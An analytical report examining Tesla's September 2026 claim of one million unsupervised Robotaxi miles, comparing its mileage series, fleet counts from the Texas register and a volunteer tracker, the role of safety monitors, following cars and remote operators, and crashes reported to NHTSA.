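# Tesla's claim of one million unsupervised Robotaxi miles, September 2026

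## The announcement and the terms needed to read it

On September 3, 2026, Tesla announced that its Robotaxi service had driven one million miles with no human supervising the car. Robotaxi is a ride-hailing service that began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Customers order trips through a phone app, and Tesla's software drives the car. Most of the fleet consists of Model Ys, the company's ordinary SUV, with a steering wheel and pedals. Tesla's previous figure for unsupervised driving, from July 22, was 380,000 miles.

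### The launch in Austin

The occasion was the commercial debut of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had shown a prototype near Los Angeles in October 2024 and has since described the car as the future backbone of the Robotaxi fleet. The event was small. Tesla did not stream it or let the media in, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2026). Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* (2026) described the guests, who took the first rides that evening, as influencers and Tesla loyalists. Musk did not attend. Executives spoke for about 15 minutes on pricing, manufacturing and technology, according to a Reuters report on GDN Online. *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (Jewiss, 2026) called the evening closer to an employee celebration than a full product unveiling.

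Public rides opened the next day at 5 p.m. Central Time, in what Tesla called "limited areas of Austin". Tesla had registered 45 Cybercabs in Texas by then. It did not say when it would start charging for Cybercab rides.

One of the speakers was Ashok Elluswamy, the executive in charge of the software that drives the cars (reports call him either vice president of AI software or head of AI). *Tesla Cybercab to launch public rides in Austin Sept 4* (Alvarez, 2026) quotes his announcement most fully: "we've achieved 1 million miles of Unsupervised Robotaxi operations as of this moment." Tesla's Robotaxi account later posted the same milestone on X. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* (2026) pointed out that Tesla did not state whether the miles all came from paid passenger trips or included testing.

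That omission leaves the Cybercab's contribution unclear. The car did not take public riders until the day after the announcement, so the million miles must come almost entirely from Model Ys unless Tesla also counted earlier Cybercab drives. Employees were riding in Cybercabs at the Austin factory by July, according to Smart Cities Dive's report on that month's earnings call. Tesla had also been testing the car in several American cities.

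The launch also led to a federal audit of the Cybercab's compliance with equipment and design standards, which does not examine how many miles the Robotaxi fleet has driven or how well. American safety rules generally require a car to have equipment such as a brake pedal and side mirrors. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, obtained an exemption for its purpose-built vehicle in July 2026. Tesla had not requested an exemption, and appears instead to have certified the Cybercab as compliant itself. The day after the launch, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened the audit to examine the process and technical data behind that certification, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

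### From the first rides to six cities

When the service opened in June 2025, every car carried a safety monitor, a Tesla employee who stops the car or takes over if the software makes a mistake. The news page *Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi rollout* (2024), in a later update, described 10 to 20 Model Ys with monitors in the passenger seat, giving rides to a handful of influencers at $4.20 a trip. A month after the opening, Fortune (2025) put the fleet at 10 cars and its unsupervised mileage at zero. Musk predicted that July that the network would expand at a "hyper-exponential rate" and be available to half the American population by the end of the year. It did not reach half the population by then, and Tesla's executives have since said that they are expanding slowly to avoid injuries and deaths.

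Tesla withdrew the monitors in stages. According to Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, employees first rode in the front seat, then followed in a second car, and finally the cars drove with no escort and occasional remote control. The article dates the first unsupervised miles to the beginning of 2026, and Jewiss likewise reports that Tesla took the monitors out of some Austin cars earlier that year. *FULL VIDEO* (Alvarez, 2026) says that unsupervised rides in Austin began in June 2026. That date is hard to reconcile with what Tesla told investors in July, when, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, Elluswamy described week-over-week growth in the unsupervised fleet's mileage "over the last several months". June 2026 is probably an error for June 2025, when the service started.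 If unsupervised driving began in early 2026, the million miles took roughly eight months, with well over half driven in the last six weeks.

The service area grew over the same period. On July 21, 2026, Tesla added Orlando and Tampa, bringing the total to six cities: Austin, Dallas and Houston in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. MediaPost's *Tesla Launches Cybercab In Lowkey, Unstreamed Event* took this list from Tesla's website. On July 22, Elluswamy told investors that the first 380,000 unsupervised miles had come from "six cities in two different states". Orlando and Tampa can have supplied only very few of those miles, unless Tesla was also counting drives from before the service opened there.

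Even in these six cities, some cars still carried monitors in September. The Reuters report and the Bloomberg preview of the launch, Claims Journal's *Tesla Readies Cybercab Launch Event That's Shrouded in Mystery* (2026), both mention them. But Electrek writes that basically all of Tesla's miles outside California are now unsupervised. These accounts can both be true if the cars with monitors drive little, but the announcement didn't include separate figures for cars with and without monitors.

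### Why the Bay Area is separate

Tesla also sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area through a service it presents as Robotaxi. A Tesla employee drives each car there, because the company has neither a California permit to run a robotaxi service nor one to test driverless vehicles without a safety driver in the front seat. Electrek says the employees drive Model Ys with Tesla's software switched on for part of the time.

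A person in that position is a driver, with a steering wheel, a brake pedal and responsibility for the trip, so no Bay Area mile can count as unsupervised, however much of it the software handled. Those miles can still count toward broader totals, such as Tesla's paid Robotaxi miles, so a figure for "Robotaxi miles" without the word "unsupervised" may include a good deal of human driving.

### Supervised, unsupervised and rider-only miles

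All these cars run a version of the software Tesla calls Full Self-Driving, or FSD. Tesla sells it to car owners as FSD (Supervised), which requires the owner to watch the road and be ready to take over. Owners had driven more than 10 billion miles this way by 2026, according to the transportation journalist Hawkins. The Robotaxi million does not include those miles.

A *supervised mile* is one the software drives while a human in the car watches and can intervene. In Tesla's usage, an *unsupervised mile* is one the software drives with no human supervising. The distinction is clear in simple cases but less clear in others.

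On a four-mile Robotaxi trip in the summer of 2025, a safety monitor would have sat in the passenger seat the whole way, with access to some of the car's controls. All four miles count as supervised, even if the monitor never touched anything. If the software lets the car drift toward a parked truck and the monitor stops the car, the trip ends without a crash. The crash record from such trips measures the combined performance of the software and the monitor, which is the main reason for wanting unsupervised miles.

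If the employee instead rides in a *following car*, a second vehicle that trails the taxi, the passenger is alone in the taxi and the employee is no longer beside the controls. These four miles do not meet the definition of a supervised mile, because no employee is in the taxi. But it would be odd to call them unsupervised, since a Tesla employee is still watching the trip. The coverage of the announcement reports no rule from Tesla for such trips.

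A later version of the same trip has no escort, only a *remote operator*, a person elsewhere who can advise the car or, in some cases, drive it over a data link. Halfway to the restaurant, roadworks block the street, and the operator steers the taxi past them for a hundred yards. Electrek takes "unsupervised" to mean that the car does all the sensing and control itself, with no human in the chain of command, though the same article notes that Tesla allows occasional remote control. Under that strict definition, the hundred yards should not count toward the total. A looser count would include all four miles, because no one was supervising the trip as a whole. How much this matters depends on how often remote operators take over.

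If the car drives the whole distance with no employee inside it or following it, and nobody steers it remotely, the trip adds four unsupervised miles under any definition of the term.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, counts *rider-only miles*, which are miles driven with no human driver or safety specialist behind the wheel. It has passed 200 million of them. The hotel-to-restaurant trip in an ordinary Waymo taxi would add four. If the taxi then drove back to the hotel empty, it would add four more, because the definition does not require a passenger. Tesla also did not say in its announcement whether it counts empty return trips.

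Small changes of wording can change what a total includes. Alvarez paraphrases the milestone as a million miles "without a human behind the wheel", which, taken literally, would also include the Austin trips of 2025, when the monitor sat on the passenger side. Tesla's own wording has also changed. In December 2026 it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, and Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether that number included supervised driving.

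### What Elluswamy said about safety

Electrek and TechRadar quote the announcement as a plain statement of mileage. Alvarez's report includes the opening words they leave out, "As a testament to safety", which show that Elluswamy was offering the distance as evidence that the cars are safe. He had gone further in July, when he told investors that the first 380,000 unsupervised miles had passed with "zero notable incidents", a phrase Tesla did not define.

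TechRadar and Electrek both attach the phrase "zero notable incidents" to the July figure, and the published reports do not support the reading that Tesla claimed a million miles without a notable incident. Neither outlet quotes Elluswamy repeating the phrase in Austin, and neither do Alvarez or the Bloomberg and Reuters reports of the launch. He may have used it at some other point in the presentation, which could be checked because two attendees, Kyle Conner of the video channel Out of Spec and the Tesla enthusiast Sawyer Merritt, filmed all of it. Without such a quotation, "zero notable incidents" applies to the first 380,000 miles, and Tesla's safety claim for the other 620,000 consists of the words "a testament to safety".

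The announcement raises the questions of whether Tesla's cars covered a million miles with nobody supervising them, and what that distance shows about safety. The second depends on how many crashes the cars had, how serious they were, and how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same roads. An accurate mileage count could still be weak evidence of safety, because serious crashes are rare enough that a small fleet may not have had one yet.

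## What Tesla's own mileage figures count

Tesla has released Robotaxi mileage totals since the service's first weeks, but they do not all count the same kind of driving. The 2025 totals cover cars with a safety monitor on board. The totals from July to October 2026 cover driving that Tesla calls unsupervised or driverless. In December the company switched to the word "autonomous", which it has not explained.

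| Date of the count | Miles | What the figure covers | Tesla employee in the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 7,000 | The first weeks of the Austin service | Yes, a safety monitor |
| October 2025 | Over 250,000 | Austin, with nobody in the driver's seat | Yes, a safety monitor |
| July 22, 2026 | Over 380,000 | "Unsupervised" miles in six cities | No |
| September 3, 2026 | 1 million | "Unsupervised Robotaxi operation" | No |
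| September 30, 2026 | Nearly 2 million | Cumulative driverless miles | No |
| October 18, 2026 | About 3.1 million | Miles in Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report | Apparently not |
| December 2, 2026 | Over 10 million | "Autonomous" miles by Model Ys and Cybercabs | Not stated |

The 250,000 miles Tesla reported in October 2025 were supervised. Some summaries list them as unsupervised because nobody sat in the driver's seat, but a Tesla employee rode in every car. ArenaEV described the monitors in the Austin program at that stage as sitting with a finger on a switch that would stop the car at once. The unsupervised count started from zero around the beginning of 2026 and reached 380,000 miles by July. Subtracting the earlier 250,000 from that total would wrongly suggest that Tesla added only 130,000 unsupervised miles in the nine months to July 2026.

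Tesla published the total for the end of September in its third-quarter results on October 21. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese-language article from Tencent's technology desk, gives the cumulative driverless distance as nearly 3.2 million kilometers, or just under 2 million miles, and the growth over the previous quarter as eight times. That implies a total at the end of June of about 250,000 miles if the distance rose to eight times its earlier level, or about 220,000 if it rose by eight times. Both are consistent with a total of 380,000 miles three weeks later, so the September figure seems to continue the series that Tesla began in July.

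On October 22 Tesla published the first of its weekly Robotaxi safety reports. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an AI-written Chinese news brief, reports that the fleet had covered 4.99 million kilometers (3.1 million miles) by October 18. Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026) cites 438,000 miles in Austin with no safety monitor aboard in the week to October 18, 30% more than the week before. It also cites 558,000 miles for the whole network in its best week.

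### Paid miles

Tesla's quarterly updates also carry a different measure, cumulative paid miles, which counts trips that customers pay for, with or without a Tesla employee in the car. Electrek earlier read about 500,000 cumulative Robotaxi miles, for the period up to November, off a chart in Tesla's report for the last quarter of 2025. *Tesla Q2 2026 earnings deck recap* (Juurikas, 2026) puts the paid total at roughly 2.4 million by the end of June 2026, with the curve steepening from February onward. Electrek put it at around 2.5 million at the time of the July earnings call, with about 900,000 miles added in each of the previous two quarters.

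Paid miles and unsupervised miles overlap, but neither contains the other. A paid driverless trip in Austin counts toward both. Bay Area trips count only toward paid miles. An empty Model Y driving across Dallas to its next customer adds no paid miles but may add unsupervised ones.

Electrek counts July's 380,000 unsupervised miles as part of the 2.5 million paid miles. If that is right, about 15% of the paid miles were unsupervised, and a Tesla employee was in the car as a monitor or driver for the other 2.1 million or so. Tesla has not said that every unsupervised mile was paid. If some were not, an employee was on board for more than 2.1 million of the paid miles.

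The unsupervised total may include unpaid driving. A rate of 900,000 paid miles a quarter is about 69,000 a week for the whole service, including the Bay Area, but unsupervised driving alone averaged about 101,000 miles a week in the six weeks after the July call. Electrek concluded that paid mileage was probably growing again after a flat quarter, and that may well be right, since Tesla had just opened new cities. But the jump could also come partly from driverless cars travelling without a paying customer. A paid total for the end of September would help to separate the two explanations. Unsupervised driving added roughly 1.7 million miles between the end of June and the end of September. If the paid total for September is well below 4.1 million (the June total of 2.4 million plus those 1.7 million), some of the quarter's unsupervised miles must have been unpaid.

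The paid total also helps interpret the October figure. The DoNews brief places the 3.1 million miles in seven cities across Texas, Florida and California. If the total included the human-driven trips in the Bay Area, it would not be a count of unsupervised miles. But it is too small to include all of the supervised driving, because the 2.1 million supervised miles and the nearly 2 million driverless miles at the end of September already add up to about 4 million. The brief more likely took its list of places from Tesla's coverage map. The map in the second-quarter update, as Juurikas describes it, shows seven metropolitan areas, including the Bay Area.

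### What Tesla has left undefined

On September 3 Elluswamy spoke of a million miles of unsupervised Robotaxi "operation", which could include all driving without supervision, such as trips to a charger. A Tesla commentator relayed this as a million "rider miles", which suggests that a passenger was in the car. The commentator may only have been borrowing from Waymo's term "rider-only", which also covers empty cars. Elluswamy's own word is better evidence of what Tesla counted.

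Driverless Robotaxis sometimes drive empty. Tesla reported two crashes to the federal regulator for June 2026, and EVwire notes that neither robotaxi had a passenger. One was waiting at a red light in Austin. The effect on the total depends on how often the cars run empty, which Tesla has not disclosed. If they drove one empty mile for every two with a passenger, a million miles of operation would include about 667,000 passenger miles.

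Miles driven without passengers can count toward a crash rate, because an empty taxi can hit a cyclist as easily as a full one. But the crashes and the miles need to cover the same driving. If Tesla counted only passenger trips in its mileage while its crash reports covered all trips, the crash rate would make the cars look more dangerous than they are. If it counted all miles but only crashes with a customer on board, the cars would look safer than they are.

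Test miles are a separate matter because a company can choose where and when it tests. The second-quarter update, which Juurikas quotes, mentions engineering test drives of Cybercabs on public roads that began that quarter. If Tesla also counted the employee rides at its Texas factory, those miles would be weak evidence about city traffic. A commenter on Electrek's article suspected that the count jumped from 380,000 to a million because Tesla had added Cybercab test miles after July.

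The Cybercabs in Texas were probably too few to explain most of the increase. If each of the 45 registered there had driven 100 miles a day for the 43 days between the two announcements, they would have added about 194,000 miles, less than a third of the increase. Tesla was also testing the car in other states, so Cybercabs could have added more. The later totals also give reason to doubt that Tesla added a batch of old test miles all at once. That would have inflated the September 3 figure and made later growth look slower, but the total grew slightly faster in the following weeks than it had before. If Tesla had added test miles steadily each week, the totals would not show such a slowdown.

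It is also unclear how many of the million miles came from trips on which an employee followed the taxi in a second car. If Tesla stopped using following cars by the end of June, those trips account for at most a quarter of the million, because Tesla had logged only 220,000 to 250,000 unsupervised miles by then. But the coverage doesn't say when the practice ended, and Tesla may have used following cars again when it opened new cities in July.

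Remote help barely changes the mileage but could greatly change what it means. Suppose a remote operator had to steer the car for a hundred yards on every four-mile trip. Subtracting those stretches would take only about 14,000 miles off a million. Yet the car would hardly deserve to be called unsupervised, since a person would have gotten it out of trouble 250,000 times. The number of interventions, which Tesla has not given, would therefore be more useful than the number of miles. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter article critical of the company, counts five cases in the latest federal crash reports in which remote operators intervened. These cases confirm that operators step in, but crash reports leave out trips on which an operator helped and nothing went wrong.

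Tesla's weekly safety report comes closest so far to clarifying what the company counts. Lambert describes the report's Austin figure as miles "with no safety monitor aboard". Taken literally, this would include empty trips, trips with a following car and stretches under remote control, since none of these involves a monitor in the taxi. But the description is Lambert's, and the weekly report began seven weeks after the launch event. The coverage includes no statement from Tesla that the million miles claimed in September were counted the same way.

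### How fast the total grew

Tesla's reported total rose from 380,000 miles on July 22 to one million on September 3, an increase of 620,000 miles in 43 days, or about 101,000 a week. TechRadar's figure of 148,000 miles a week is too high. At that rate, 620,000 miles would take about 29 days, so the 380,000 count would have to date from August 5, two weeks after Tesla announced it. If Tesla compiled the July figure some days before the earnings call, the interval was longer than 43 days and the weekly average was lower than 101,000.

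An average also doesn't show growth within the period. The total rose by a factor of 2.63 in 6.14 weeks, or about 17% a week, compounded. At that rate, it doubles in about a month, and half of the million miles date from after August 3. If the growth was steady, the fleet drove about 65,000 miles in the first week of the period and about 146,000 in the last. TechRadar's figure is thus close to a plausible pace for the days just before the launch, but it is wrong as an average for the six weeks.

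In July Tesla said that its unsupervised fleet's mileage had grown at a double-digit weekly rate for months, and Fox Business reported that Elluswamy expected growth to continue at such a rate through the rest of the year. A 17% rise in the total does not confirm this by itself, because the total keeps rising even if the fleet drives the same distance every week. Starting from 380,000 miles, a fleet driving a constant 101,000 miles a week would also have reached a million on September 3. The later totals are needed to determine whether weekly driving grew.

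| Interval in 2026 | Days | Miles added | Average per week | Weekly growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 to September 3 | 43 | 620,000 | 101,000 | 17% |
| September 3 to September 30 | 27 | Just under 1 million | About 256,000 | 19% |
| September 30 to October 18 | 18 | 1.1 million | About 430,000 | 19% |
| October 18 to December 2 | 45 | 6.9 million | About 1.07 million | 20% |

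A constant pace would have brought the total to about 1.4 million by the end of September, but Tesla reported nearly 2 million, so weekly driving grew. The weekly average rose by about 20% a week between August and mid-September and by about 18% a week from then until early October, measured from the middle of one interval to the middle of the next. Tesla's claim of double-digit growth holds up for these months, as far as its own totals can confirm it. The weekly figures that Lambert cites are also consistent with this growth. One would expect a best week of 558,000 miles from a fleet that averaged 430,000 a week over the preceding two and a half weeks and was still growing.

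The earlier part of the claim is harder to check. Based on the June total implied by the third-quarter results, the fleet drove between 41,000 and 51,000 unsupervised miles a week in the first three weeks of July, about half the average for the next six weeks. That again looks like double-digit growth. There are no dated unsupervised totals for the spring.

All these checks compare Tesla's figures with one another. They can reveal an inconsistency, such as a total that jumps when the company changes what it counts, but not a counting rule that was generous from the start and never changed.

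### The ten million "autonomous" miles

The last row of the table assumes that all 10 million miles in the December 2 figure were unsupervised. On that assumption, the figure fits the earlier growth almost exactly. Growth of 20% a week from 3.1 million on October 18 gives 10 million on December 2, and the total had been growing by about 19% a week since early September. Tesla's wording also slightly supports this reading. In the Chinese version of the October earnings call that 苏 gives, Musk describes the driverless fleet's mileage as fully autonomous miles, so the company may use the two terms interchangeably.

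The December total may include paid miles driven with an employee in the car. Tesla had at least 2.1 million of these by July, and the Bay Area service has added more since. If between 2.1 and 3 million of them went into the December total, the unsupervised part would be between 7 and 7.9 million. To reach that from 3.1 million in 45 days, the unsupervised total would have had to grow by 13 to 16% a week, which is slower than in September. That range includes the growth of about 15% a week that a questioner on the October call assumed when asking when Robotaxi would become profitable. At exactly 15%, the unsupervised total on December 2 would have been 7.6 million.

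Weekly mileage probably grew on either reading. If the fleet had stayed at its October best of 558,000 miles a week, it would have reached about 6.7 million unsupervised miles by December 2. Tesla would then have needed 3.3 million miles from other driving to reach 10 million, which is possible only if it counted nearly every supervised trip since 2025 or a lot of testing. Kothari also suggests that Tesla may have counted testing on public roads before paid rides began.

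If all 10 million miles were unsupervised, the cars must have driven about 1.7 million miles in the final week, or some 180 miles a day for each of the roughly 1,300 vehicles that Kothari cites from a tracking site. If the December total includes 3 million supervised miles, the daily figure is about half that. Both figures are plausible for a taxi, so the size of the fleet does not settle whether all the miles were unsupervised.

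Tesla did not break down the mileage in its December milestone, but its weekly safety reports track miles driven without a monitor aboard. If the cumulative figure in the report nearest to December 2 is close to 10 million, Tesla used "autonomous" to mean "unsupervised". If it is closer to 7 or 8 million, the milestone also included miles driven with a monitor in the car, or test miles that the reports leave out.

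## What outsiders can observe of the fleet

Nobody outside Tesla measures how far the Robotaxis drive, but outsiders can count the cars to check whether the fleet was large enough to cover the distance Tesla claims. The counts come from a Texas state register, volunteers who record the cars they see and ride in, and journalists who try the service.

### The Texas register

Companies register their automated vehicles with the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. Tesla had not disclosed its fleet size until new regulations made it public in May 2026, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal. On June 9 the register listed 59 Teslas. At the Cybercab launch in early September, it listed 420, including 45 Cybercabs, according to Reuters figures that TechRadar cites.

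*特斯拉将Cybercab纳入Robotaxi运营体系，登记45辆* (车圈内参, 2026), from a Chinese automotive account, gave a total of only about 314 on September 1: 269 Model Ys and the same 45 Cybercabs. If both counts are right, Tesla registered about a hundred Model Ys in the week of the launch. Those cars can't have contributed much to the million miles.

Registration allows a car to operate but doesn't show that it carries passengers. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reported that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs registered in the state by late November. Electrek wrote on launch day that only a small fraction of the registered Model Ys were in operation at any given time. The register also leaves out the Florida cities and doesn't show where in Texas a car operates. So 420 is an upper limit on the Texas fleet in early September, and much too high for most of the previous six weeks.

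### What the volunteers count

Most press estimates of the working fleet come from Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced website created by Ethan McKanna. According to the site's *Methodology*, people who spot a Robotaxi submit its license plate with a photo, and riders log their trips with a screenshot. Administrators check each submission before adding it to the database.

The site also estimates the number of active cars from the waiting times Tesla quotes at fixed points around a city. If two points at opposite ends of Austin both show a four-minute wait, one car cannot serve both, so at least two must be working. Repeating this for all the points gives a lower and an upper bound, and the site publishes their geometric mean as its main estimate. For example, bounds of four and nine cars give an estimate of six. This method misses cars that are charging or outside the sampled area.

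According to the site, it may significantly undercount the fleet because it includes only the cars its users have found. Its mileage estimates also can't be used to check Tesla's figures independently. The model for Austin takes Tesla's cumulative totals as fixed points and uses the sightings only to spread the miles over the days in between. The weekly mileage chart that Lambert discussed in October also takes its Tesla figures from the company's safety reports.

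In early summer 2026, the tracker seemed to show that the service had stopped growing. In June, Electrek reported, users had seen 31 cars in the previous seven days, of which 26 were in Texas and only 14 ran without a monitor. Electrek's *Tesla adds Robotaxi in Tampa and Orlando* (2026) reports that Austin had about 17 unsupervised cars by July 21, down from roughly 25 in late April, and that Dallas had four. TBBW's *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Tampa* (2026) cites a steeper fall in Austin, from 29 to 17, and a drop from six cars to none in Houston. On July 22, Tesla claimed double-digit weekly growth.

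McKanna revised the counts in August. The tracker had just shown 28 active unsupervised cars across all six cities, but he identified 54 in Austin alone and about 30 more in Dallas and Houston. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* explains that some of the site's data had been lagging and that better sources turned up cars it had missed. Tesla had also expanded unsupervised driving in the meantime, so the increase was partly real. It is now hard to tell how much of the earlier decline was real.

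McKanna interned on Tesla's Robotaxi team that summer, and the revision favored Tesla, which is a reason for caution. But riders posting on Reddit and X also described the change in Austin, and no comparable count exists.

### Long waits and what they imply about growth

A Bloomberg reporter who tested the Austin service over several weeks before the June article waited up to 30 minutes for a car. At times the app showed high demand and did not accept bookings. One driverless car arrived at a Tesla showroom and then would not start. A remote assistant advised ordering another, which was 13 minutes away. Other cars stopped across the street from the destination or several buildings away, and one let the reporter out in an alley, where it briefly blocked a truck.

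One person's ten rides are a small sample, but the waits agree with the low car counts. Reuters also reported in July that service in Tesla's cities was often limited to outlying areas (*Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

These reports make the later growth more believable. A service with a few dozen cars can double by adding a few dozen more, and where customers already wait half an hour, each new car should find passengers quickly. The number of registered cars rose from 59 on June 9 to 420 in early September, or about 17% a week. Tesla's cumulative unsupervised mileage grew at the same rate between late July and early September. The match is partly luck, since the periods differ and many registered cars were idle, but it suggests mileage rose mainly because Tesla put more cars on the road.

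Adding cars would not by itself prevent failures like the ride that did not start. In April Musk blamed the slow expansion on "convenience issues", such as cars that get stuck at railroad crossings or circle construction sites endlessly. Unless the software improves, a fleet seven times as large will need about seven times as many rescues.

### Whether the miles fit the cars

The claimed average of 101,000 miles a week between July 22 and September 3 comes to 14,400 miles a day. That is 34 miles a day for each of the 420 registered cars, or 144 if only 100 cars were in use.

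For comparison, Waymo averaged 3.90 million rider-only miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lambert's figures. Electrek puts Waymo's fleet at roughly 3,000 cars. Together, these figures imply about 186 miles per car per day.

| Period in 2026 | Miles a day | Cars | Where the car count comes from | Miles per car per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 to 22 | 5,900 to 7,300 | 21 | Robotaxi Tracker, July | 280 to 350 |
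| July 1 to 22 | 5,900 to 7,300 | 59 | Texas register, June 9 | 100 to 120 |
| Mid-August | About 14,000 | 84 | Robotaxi Tracker, revised | About 170 |
| July 22 to September 3 | 14,400 | 420 | Texas register, early September | 34 |
| Waymo, April to June | 557,000 | About 3,000 | Electrek | 186 |

The tracker's July count of 21 cars is too low to fit Tesla's mileage. Each car would have had to drive 280 to 350 miles a day, which at an average of 15 miles an hour in city traffic takes 19 to 23 hours and leaves almost no time for charging or cleaning. Either Tesla overstated its mileage or the tracker missed many cars. The August revision suggests that the tracker missed cars, because it listed three times as many in Texas alone as the site had been showing for all six cities. If the site was missing the same proportion in July, there were about 63 cars then, close to the number registered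 in June. That is probably too high, because some of the cars added in August were new. A reasonable estimate is 40 to 60 unsupervised cars in July.

The evidence is better for mid-August. The count of 84 cars excludes Florida and any cars that volunteers missed, so the working fleet probably numbered between 85 and somewhat over 100. If total mileage grew steadily, the daily mileage in mid-August was close to the six-week average, and each car drove an average of 140 to 170 miles a day. That is a little less than a Waymo car drives, and ordinary for a taxi that works most of the day.

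The claimed mileage is therefore plausible for a fleet of this size, but this check could only have caught a large exaggeration. If the same cars had driven 80 miles a day, Tesla would have covered about half the distance it claimed for those six weeks, and an outsider counting license plates could not have told the difference.

### Whether monitors were still aboard in September

TechRadar wrote after the launch that standard Robotaxis often still have safety monitors behind the wheel, which conflicts with Electrek's account of almost entirely unsupervised driving outside the Bay Area. For Austin, the largest market, the tracker's August data support Electrek. All 170 rides logged there over two weeks ran without a monitor, including some in cars that users had earlier marked as supervised. If one ride in 20 had still carried a monitor, a random sample of 170 rides would have about a 1 in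 6,000 chance of including none with a monitor. The logged rides were not quite a random sample, because users of a tracking site tend to be enthusiasts, but that bias would have to be very strong for the log to show no monitors if they were common.

TechRadar's description fits the early summer better. Monitors sat in the front seat on three of the Bloomberg reporter's ten rides, and in June the tracker still showed about 12 supervised cars in Texas. The description also fits the Bay Area.

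It is less clear whether rides in the other cities were unsupervised. On July 22, *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026) reported unsupervised rides in six metropolitan areas, but Electrek had noted the day before that Tesla typically opened new markets with an employee monitoring from inside the car. In Dallas, Model Ys did not run around the clock without a safety operator in the driver's seat until November 11, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article doesn't explain whether an employee had sat there at certain hours before that date or whether the driverless service had closed at night.

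According to 凤凰网, Tesla's first safety report lists 608,130 miles driven without a monitor in Dallas between January 22 and October 18, the second-highest total after Austin's. Some cars outside Austin probably still carried monitors in September, but TechRadar's statement that they often did was out of date for Texas.

### Cars that followed the taxis

Employees may still be watching a taxi whose front seats are empty. When Tesla began removing monitors from some Austin rides in January 2026, cars carrying safety monitors followed the taxis, according to Electrek's *Tesla begins ‘engineering tests’ of first production Cybercab in Austin*. The same article reports that Tesla had moved its monitors from the passenger seat to the driver's seat in September 2025. Tesla described its October 2025 miles as driven with nobody in the driver's seat, which is hard to reconcile with that move unless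 it affected only some cars.

Rides without a monitor were rare at first. In January, the Tesla enthusiast David Moss reported that it took him 58 Robotaxis to get one. In April, Electrek (2026) still described the supposedly unsupervised rides as often supervised from outside the car. Later that spring, its article on the Cybercab tests referred to "trailing human support" in the present tense. Tesla therefore seems to have used trailing cars for at least three months, though mostly when the fleet was driving few miles.

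How much a ride with a following car shows about the software depends on whether the car's crew could stop the taxi, which is unclear. The crew can report a problem and reach a stranded passenger within seconds. If they could also stop the taxi, the ride was close to a supervised one; otherwise, the software still had to avoid every collision by itself. Reuters described the 380,000 miles announced in July as rides without an "in-vehicle" monitor, which fits both cases.

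### The Houston crash and remote driving

Remote operators are harder for outsiders to observe than the cars that follow Robotaxis. Tesla's operators work in Austin and the Bay Area. A passenger may hear one over the car's speaker, but someone on the pavement sees only an empty driver's seat. In August, a rider filmed a Robotaxi hesitating in front of a row of plastic posts and then driving through them. Nobody outside Tesla could tell whether a remote operator had approved the maneuver.

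The clearest record of remote operation comes from a minor crash in Houston. On a clear afternoon in May 2026, a Model Y with no passenger stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. While receiving remote support, the car went onto a grassy slope. The operator kept trying to recover it and, at 2 miles an hour, hit a tree stump hidden in the grass. No one was injured, the airbags did not deploy, and the car did not need a tow.

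Tesla reported the crash to the federal regulator in June, and Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) made it widely known in July. Electrek noted that Houston had only three active cars at the time, one of which had needed a rescue about a month after the service opened there.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), which reproduces Tesla's filing, lists the driver type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)" and the automated driving system as "Verified Engaged". So Tesla recorded a remote human as the driver even though it also recorded the software as switched on.

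Engineers distinguish *remote assistance* from *remote driving*. In remote assistance, a person advises the car, for instance by suggesting a route around an obstacle, but the software still drives. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates. Tesla calls the Houston employee a "remote assistance operator", but also says that the operator was recovering the vehicle when it hit the stump. Electrek and Motorhead read this as remote driving, and the driver-type entry supports that reading.

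Two earlier crashes in Austin are less ambiguous. In July 2025 a car would not move forward, and its monitor asked for help. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the curb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026 another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that each car had a monitor behind the wheel and no passengers.

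Three of the five such crashes that Motorhead counted happened after Tesla began removing monitors in January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. Tesla reported its system as engaged in every case, and in two reports it did not mark a remote operator in the driver field. If Tesla counts mileage the same way, its unsupervised total includes miles that remote operators drove manually.

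Waymo has a stricter policy. It stated in a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey that it had not used remote driving. Its staff give guidance, which the car's software can accept or reject. The one exception is a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stuck car out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said it had never used this tool outside training.

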